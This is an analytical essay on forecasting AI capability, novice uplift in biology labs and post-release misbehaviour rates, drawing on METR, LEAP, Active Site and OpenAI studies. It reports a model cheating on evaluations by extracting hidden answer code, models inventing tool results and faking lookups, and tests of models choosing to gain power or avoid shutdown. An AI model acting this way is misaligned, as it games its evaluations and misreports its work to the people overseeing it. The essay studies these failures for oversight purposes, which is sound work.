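*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has collected monthly forecasts from a more senior group since mid-2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The researchers chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel's forecasts are a good stand-in for the advice that regulators get. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys.

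Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and has since joined the AI evaluator METR, published a separate set of forecasts for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI Digest has run its survey again too, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited answers until January 25, but its questions are about the state of AI at the end of December, so the scoring is still to come. Several of the other forecasts can already be compared with events:

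| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts, late 2025) | at least 33% |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance (LEAP experts, mid-2025) | proof in November 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on the ForecastBench test | by 2028 (LEAP superforecasters, early 2026) | probable tie by July 2026 |
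| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, end of 2026 | 169 (Cotra, January 2026) | 174 in November |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on its hard set to reach 33% only at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. According to a reader's comment below the post, the hard set had just 15 problems, of which the four leading models had each solved one and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but with so few problems, solving three or four more can look like several years of progress.

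People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 25 years. In November 2026, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. A single event can't refute a 10% forecast, but LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also gives the panelists' reasons. Those who gave low probabilities often cited the slow rate at which mathematicians had solved the problems, or said that AI lacked the creativity. Those who gave high ones pointed to AI's rapid gains on the olympiad and FrontierMath. Both groups were extrapolating, and AI's recent gains turned out to be a better guide than the history of the problems. Some panelists also thought that the prize's two-year waiting period would rule out an early date whatever AI achieved, so a few of the low forecasts may reflect the rules of the prize.

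ForecastBench compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as the median superforecaster's prediction for when AI would beat superforecasters on it. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was already reporting a likely tie, which is short of a win but earlier than the prediction suggested.

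The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. The best score was 154 when Cotra made the forecast, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Part of the gap may come from the index itself, since GPT-6 Astra was listed at 166 in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and at 169 in the later newsletter. Even if the whole scale has drifted up by three points, the forecast was a little low. Cotra had estimated that an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the main FrontierMath problems. If that is roughly right, AI has already passed the 75% that LEAP's median expert expected by 2030.

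### When the measurement gives out

METR measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would grow from just under five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

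It may never be possible to score that guess. METR's estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete had a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones in the set (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of roughly 16 hours, at the top of METR's range (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

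When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

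METR's staff are outside evaluators, and among the few real overseers with published forecasts. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a prediction market page, describes an informal poll of about a dozen of them. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32, provided METR was still reporting a similar measure. Models reached about 16 hours by May. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. That doubt about the measure may be more useful to an approver than the other forecasts, because a rule that takes effect when a model passes 32 hours gives no protection if the tests can't distinguish 20 hours from 60.

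### Which way the errors run

Most of these forecasts were too low. Exceptions include SWE-Bench Verified in 2025 and Cotra's forecasts that year, which were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. People who follow AI closely seem to make smaller errors than typical experts and superforecasters, and to err more evenly in both directions. But in 2026 even their forecasts were too low. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that AI coding had advanced faster than its authors expected, even though they are known for expecting fast progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten predictions in August and judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than forecast, with mathematics the furthest ahead, though AI systems were still far from being able to plan a wedding.

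Scoring forecasts before their deadlines somewhat exaggerates experts' tendency to underestimate AI progress. If experts predict that AI will reach a milestone in 2030, a model that reaches it in 2026 immediately shows they were too cautious, but nobody can show they were too optimistic until 2030 has passed. The long-range LEAP forecasts that can be scored today are therefore necessarily ones that were too cautious. This bias can't explain the results of the 2022 tournament or the one-year forecasts, because their deadlines have passed or are only weeks away.

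The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts allow a direct check of whether extending the past trend would have been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting point of 1.5 hours at 80% success on April 20, and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which is about how fast METR's horizons doubled from 2019 to 2025. In the short run, then, the experts were following the old trend. But they didn't expect the horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030, which is 2.4 doublings from the starting point in three and a half years or more, or one every 18 months at the fastest. They were assuming that progress would soon become much slower, but a new model doubled the horizon before the survey closed. The superforecasters, who had predicted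 slower progress than the experts in 2022, expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028.

Extending past trends gave more accurate forecasts than expecting a slowdown, but these forecasts were also too low. The Epoch index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Starting from 154, that rate leads almost exactly to Cotra's forecast of 169, and the actual figure was about four months ahead of that path. The long-run trend in METR's 50% horizon pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but models had already reached about 16 hours by May. AI revenue in 2025 exceeded its trend by a wider margin. Many respondents assumed it would keep growing by a factor of two to three a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

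Extending a trend also takes judgement, because the forecaster has to decide where it starts. After o3's jump on FrontierMath, one analyst at Epoch AI thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast, but the result was 40.7%. A year or two of results is a better basis for a trend than a single jump. On this record, an overseer should start from that longer trend and forecast slower progress only for a specific reason, such as a benchmark nearing its maximum. Finding it hard to imagine a machine doing the task has so far been a poor reason to expect slower progress.

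This advice applies to test scores, and people who use those scores to predict practical work may err in the opposite direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extending METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extensions predicted. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An approver who follows the trend may therefore forecast a benchmark score about right and still expect too much of the model outside the test.

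## Predicting what people will manage to do with an AI system

A capable model causes harm through misuse only if people succeed at something dangerous with it. Someone could get correct answers from a model to every question about a dangerous experiment and still fail at the experiment. An overseer therefore has to forecast uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance, as well as the model's capability. Uplift is harder to observe because measuring it requires comparing a group of people who have the model with a group who don't.

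The best evidence comes from biology, where one study compared experts' forecasts with a test score and another compared them with what beginners achieved in a laboratory.

### A test score that came years early

In the first study, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and some were faculty at top-ranked laboratories. The experts are more like the outside specialists whom AI companies consult than the executives who approve a release.

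The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The experts then estimated the risk again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. The median rose to 1.5% under the assumption that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts' forecasts imply that safeguards could undo about nine-tenths of such an increase. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These forecasts are opinions about measures that nobody has tested at that scale.

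One forecast about capability could be scored almost at once, unlike the forecasts for 2028. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

When the institute surveyed another group of experts and superforecasters after the o3 result, their median estimate of the risk was again 0.3%, although the first group's answers, taken literally, meant it should now be five times higher. The comparison is loose, because the second group contained more generalists and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Still, when experts say "if a model passes this test, the risk is 1.5%", an overseer should be wary of assuming that they will believe this once a model passes.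 The first group may have taken an early pass as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every other way too.

### What 153 beginners achieved

The test score didn't show how much a beginner would gain from such a model. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tried to find out in the summer of 2025. In its study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for parts of building a virus. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so blocked questions can't explain the outcome.

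The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 who had only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%).

Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted both figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet and models |
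|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

With so few successes, chance could explain some of the gap, especially for the internet-only group. If that group's true success rate had been 12%, it would have had a 9% chance of five or fewer successes. But if the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer would have been below one in a million, and even at the superforecasters' 16% it would have been about 0.4%. The forecasters clearly overestimated how often beginners would succeed with models, though they may have been about right on beginners without them.

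Hong and colleagues, who designed the trial, were even further off than the median forecaster. When deciding how many people to recruit, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

Whether the trial rules out the forecast uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The median forecasts implied that models would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The observed rate was 1.4 points lower with models, with a 95% interval from roughly 9 points lower to 6 points higher, which rules out a 15-point gain. The forecasts also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

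To get more out of the data, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* combines all the tasks in one statistical model, which was chosen after the results were known. It estimates that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI models also got further on almost every intermediate step. The largest difference on a single task was 69% against 55%, for growing cells. The most likely interpretation is that AI models gave a modest benefit, and a large one is unlikely.

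### Which forecasters came closest

The superforecasters' medians were nearest to the results and the virologists' were furthest away. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so their description of this order as robust is somewhat overstated. The difference between the virologists and everyone else in forecasts for the group with models came closest to the threshold (p = 0.065), while the comparisons of superforecasters with all the experts gave p = 0.24 and p = 0.73. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample at random, the order held in a little over three-quarters of the draws.

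The ranking of the forecasters also depends on the question. The virologists' biggest mistake was to expect 30% of beginners to succeed without any AI. Going by the medians, they expected models to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The combined estimate is that it rose by a factor of 1.4, which is closer to the virologists' forecast. The virologists may have misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn.

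The superforecasters may also have succeeded simply because they gave the lowest numbers and the true numbers were low. Superforecasters had also given lower numbers than experts for AI's benchmark scores in 2022, and that time it made them less accurate.

### From uplift to the risk of an outbreak

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues report that 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 changed nothing and nine raised theirs, which contradicts their summary that most revised downwards. Among the 15 forecasters whose predictions had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

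These are small changes for people who had just learned that their predicted success rate for beginners with models was about five times the actual rate. Small changes can be reasonable, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one, on accidents in ordinary laboratories, and on attackers with far more training than an undergraduate.

The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found a stronger result, with 25% of beginners succeeding with models and 5% without. Their median estimate would then rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar conversion using historical cases and expert estimates. If AI raises the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also shows significant results in a study of attack planning, the yearly chance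 of an epidemic from a lone attacker might go from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is a sixfold increase for ten points of uplift, compared with roughly a doubling for twenty points in the forecasters' estimates. The two conversions cover different tasks and different kinds of outbreak, which explains some of the gap. But even an approver with a perfect measurement of uplift would have to choose between conversions like these.

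### Why the models helped so little

The trial was short, its subjects were beginners, and the models it used are now old. These limits matter a great deal to an overseer who wants to apply the result to real misuse, but they don't excuse the forecasters' errors, because the forecasters were predicting the outcome of this trial.

More time might have helped the group with access to models. Its members were further along than the other group at most steps when the eight weeks ended, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. On the other hand, participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work.

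Inexperience seems to have hindered participants in using the models as well as in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model, or might gain less because they have less to learn. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a piece for METR (2026) that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run, and that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one underestimate or overestimate real effects.

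Beginners do very well with models when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models were about four times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as those with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The groups were small, with ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy for the written questions, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience for the coding tasks. But the contrast with the laboratory is large, and one possible explanation is that beginners there lacked hands-on skill.

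In November 2026, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the Active Site trial complicated that conclusion. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) draws on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one of the three core tasks, the original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice about a step that requires no manual skill.

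According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If better advice had led all 60 people who started the task to use a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well were probably more capable in general. If the success rate on the three core tasks together had also doubled, it would have reached about 10%, still far below the forecast of 27%. Bad advice from old models explains some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

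Newer models are still better at knowing biology than at doing it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge. The criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decision, which may not always have been the best one. Also, a beginner would need help following an established procedure, which is easier than making research decisions. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which finds that researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it at the laboratory bench.

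Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than any of this evidence. After seeing the first results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of beginners using models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of little more than one participant's success. This is close agreement for forecasts based on only four successes. Given the reanalysis and how often people have underestimated new models, 7% looks more likely to be too low than too high.

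### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR tested whether software developers forecast uplift better when they use the tools themselves, on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

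| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured** | **19% more** |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and their estimate of its effect hardly changed after they had used it for the whole study.

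The beginners in the Active Site trial did learn from experience. Between the second week and the eighth, those who had AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The beginners may have had clearer feedback than developers get, because a failed experiment is hard to miss, while a developer who finishes a task in two hours never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

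Newer tools have probably changed the effect. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these figures understate the time saved, because the keenest users refused to take part and 30–50% of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The original forecast of 24% less time was badly wrong in early 2025, but it falls within the returning developers' interval for the later tools. An uplift forecast that is wrong on the day of release can become accurate a few months later, so it should name the version of the tool and the date.

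People's reports of their own gains remain much higher than the experiments suggest. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. They claimed a smaller gain, 1.4 to 2 times, in the value of their work, a measure that gives less weight to unimportant extras. METR could inspect the output of two of the seven people who had reported the largest gains, and is confident that both had overstated them. Of all the groups in the survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. METR suggests this may be because they knew about the earlier experiment. If that's right, learning about a measured error can correct people's estimates even when using the tool doesn't.

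When deciding whether to release a model, AI companies want to know how much it speeds up AI research, and some ask their staff. METR notes that Anthropic's safety documents for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 include surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the one for Claude Mythos Preview includes a poll of 130. An approver who takes such answers at face value will probably overestimate the speed-up. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity instead, and asking about the value of the work rather than its speed.

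### Right by accident

In biology, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated what beginners could do with them. Both errors could come from believing that test scores and practical help go closely together. Someone who believes this and sees that AI isn't yet much use in a laboratory will expect low test scores. Once the scores are high, the same person will expect AI to help beginners a lot. The forecasts for the Active Site trial came after o3's result, which fits this explanation, though the two studies mostly surveyed different people and neither tested the explanation. Hong and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the second error, which is that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science.

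Opposite errors can cancel when an overseer multiplies the links of a risk forecast. For misuse it helps to add one more link, U, for the extra share of attempts that succeed because people have a capable model. Leaving the other links aside:

**extra successes per 100 attempts = 100 × C × U**

In an invented example, an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model will match expert virologists (C = 0.2), and that such a model would raise beginners' success by 15 percentage points (U = 0.15). In fact the model does match them, and the true gain is three points. The overseer's forecast depends on which facts have come to light:

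| What the overseer has learned | C | U | Forecast of extra successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| The model's test score | 1 | 0.15 | 15 |
| The result of an uplift trial | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Both facts | 1 | 0.03 | 3 |

The overseer who knows neither fact gets exactly the right answer, because one estimate is five times too low, the other is five times too high, and the errors cancel. Learning only one of the facts makes the forecast wrong by a factor of five. Accurate overall forecasts therefore don't prove that an overseer understands the system, and an overseer who records only the final number can't tell whether it was right because errors cancelled.

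Test scores nearly always arrive before trial results. Righetti writes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial occupied four people full-time for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. An overseer who raises C as soon as the scores arrive but leaves U at an old guess will overestimate the danger for months. When a trial corrects U, the new value applies to models that companies have since replaced. If newer models help beginners more, the overseer will then underestimate the danger.

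Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the quicker tests mean. Between trials, a company can release models, then tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly. But that works only for models that stay under the company's control, because a company can't take back weights it has already published.

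## Estimating how often a model will misbehave after release

Many harms can occur without an attacker, such as when a chatbot invents a fact, claims to have finished a job that it never did, or feeds a user's delusions. For these harms, the overseer mainly needs to know F, the share of occasions on which the system fails. Developers usually estimate F by testing the model before release and counting the failures. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

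### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean test one time in twenty. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the answer for small p is:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use the model a million times a day, the test result is consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three million trials without a failure.

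The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But a clean test says very little about how much lower:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

A model that fails once a day and one that fails 100 times a day will both probably pass this test. Doubling the length of a run without failures only halves the upper bound on the failure rate, however the run affects observers' confidence.

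*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations. A failure with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers who try 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions have run far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure and that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with a customer.

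### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting failures doesn't show how likely a model was to fail on the queries it handled safely. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on the 500th attempt. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 can look as harmless on a single try as one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

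Their method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a much larger deployment:

1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries that the model will get in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. The cheap way is to calculate, from the model's own word probabilities, how likely it is to give one particular harmful answer. The expensive way is to sample many replies and count the bad ones.
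3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line: ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. The riskiest of n queries should score about as high as one query in n does, so replace the share with 1/n and solve for the score.

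The result, and the conversion back to a probability, are:

**ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a**

**p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))**

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 0.75, and the forecast continues like this:

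| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

The worst query in the test produces the behaviour about once in 1,000 tries, but the worst of a million queries should produce it about once in 18 tries.

The same curve also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply.

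To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments that were mostly 10 to 900 times larger, and compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

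| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 or so on average, and an approver couldn't tell which forecasts those were. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even the bad misses were small in percentage points. Forecasts based on bigger tests were more accurate, coming within a factor of ten 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

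The tail method's errors were also safer, because it gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is closer to what a real attacker would see. The average error in the highest probability fell to a factor of about 1.5, and forecasts of whether that probability would pass 50% were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, they gave Claude thousands of job descriptions and multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power or avoid being switched off. Where no job description in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the tail method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

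The forecast here comes from a formula, and most of the people who applied it worked for the company that built the models. They knew that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. An approver doesn't know that, because users find new purposes for a model and attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecast also depends entirely on ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change it a lot.

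### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company with a popular chatbot can draw realistic queries from its users' past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often the company's next model would misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already used what it learned in decisions about deployment. This puts these researchers closer to real overseers than most forecasters with a published record.

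The team takes a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. It removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and GPT-5 Thinking grades every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The team uses the share of replies with each fault as its forecast. It freezes the forecasts and the grading instructions, and after the release it runs the same grader on real conversations.

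The main test used GPT-5.4 Thinking and about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The team filed a first set of forecasts before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed the final set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by a *multiplicative error*:

**error = the larger of forecast ÷ actual and actual ÷ forecast**

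A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Forecasting 10 cases when there are 15 gives an error of 1.5, and so does forecasting 15 when there are 10.

Across the releases that the team studied, the simulation's median error was 1.5. Simply forecasting that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one also gave a median error of about 1.5, going by the published rates for GPT-5.4. In the formal comparison that the team had planned, which used a logarithmic score, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

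Williams and colleagues first got a more promising result from this comparison (p = 0.20), but they had mistakenly entered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The error made the no-change rule look worse than it was. They corrected it and published both sets of results.

A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

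| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual | Error of forecast | Error of no-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

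The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. An approver who relied on the previous model's record would not have expected the increase.

The simulation's worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had looked something up. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. At a million replies a day, the forecast rate would produce 17 cases a day and the actual rate 352. This fault is minor, but an approver would worry that the next 21-fold error could involve something worse.

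### How well it predicts large changes

Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when a rate changes a lot, which is when an approver most needs a warning. It beat the no-change rule in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favors the simulation, because the no-change rule is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 whenever the rate changes that much. The approver also doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

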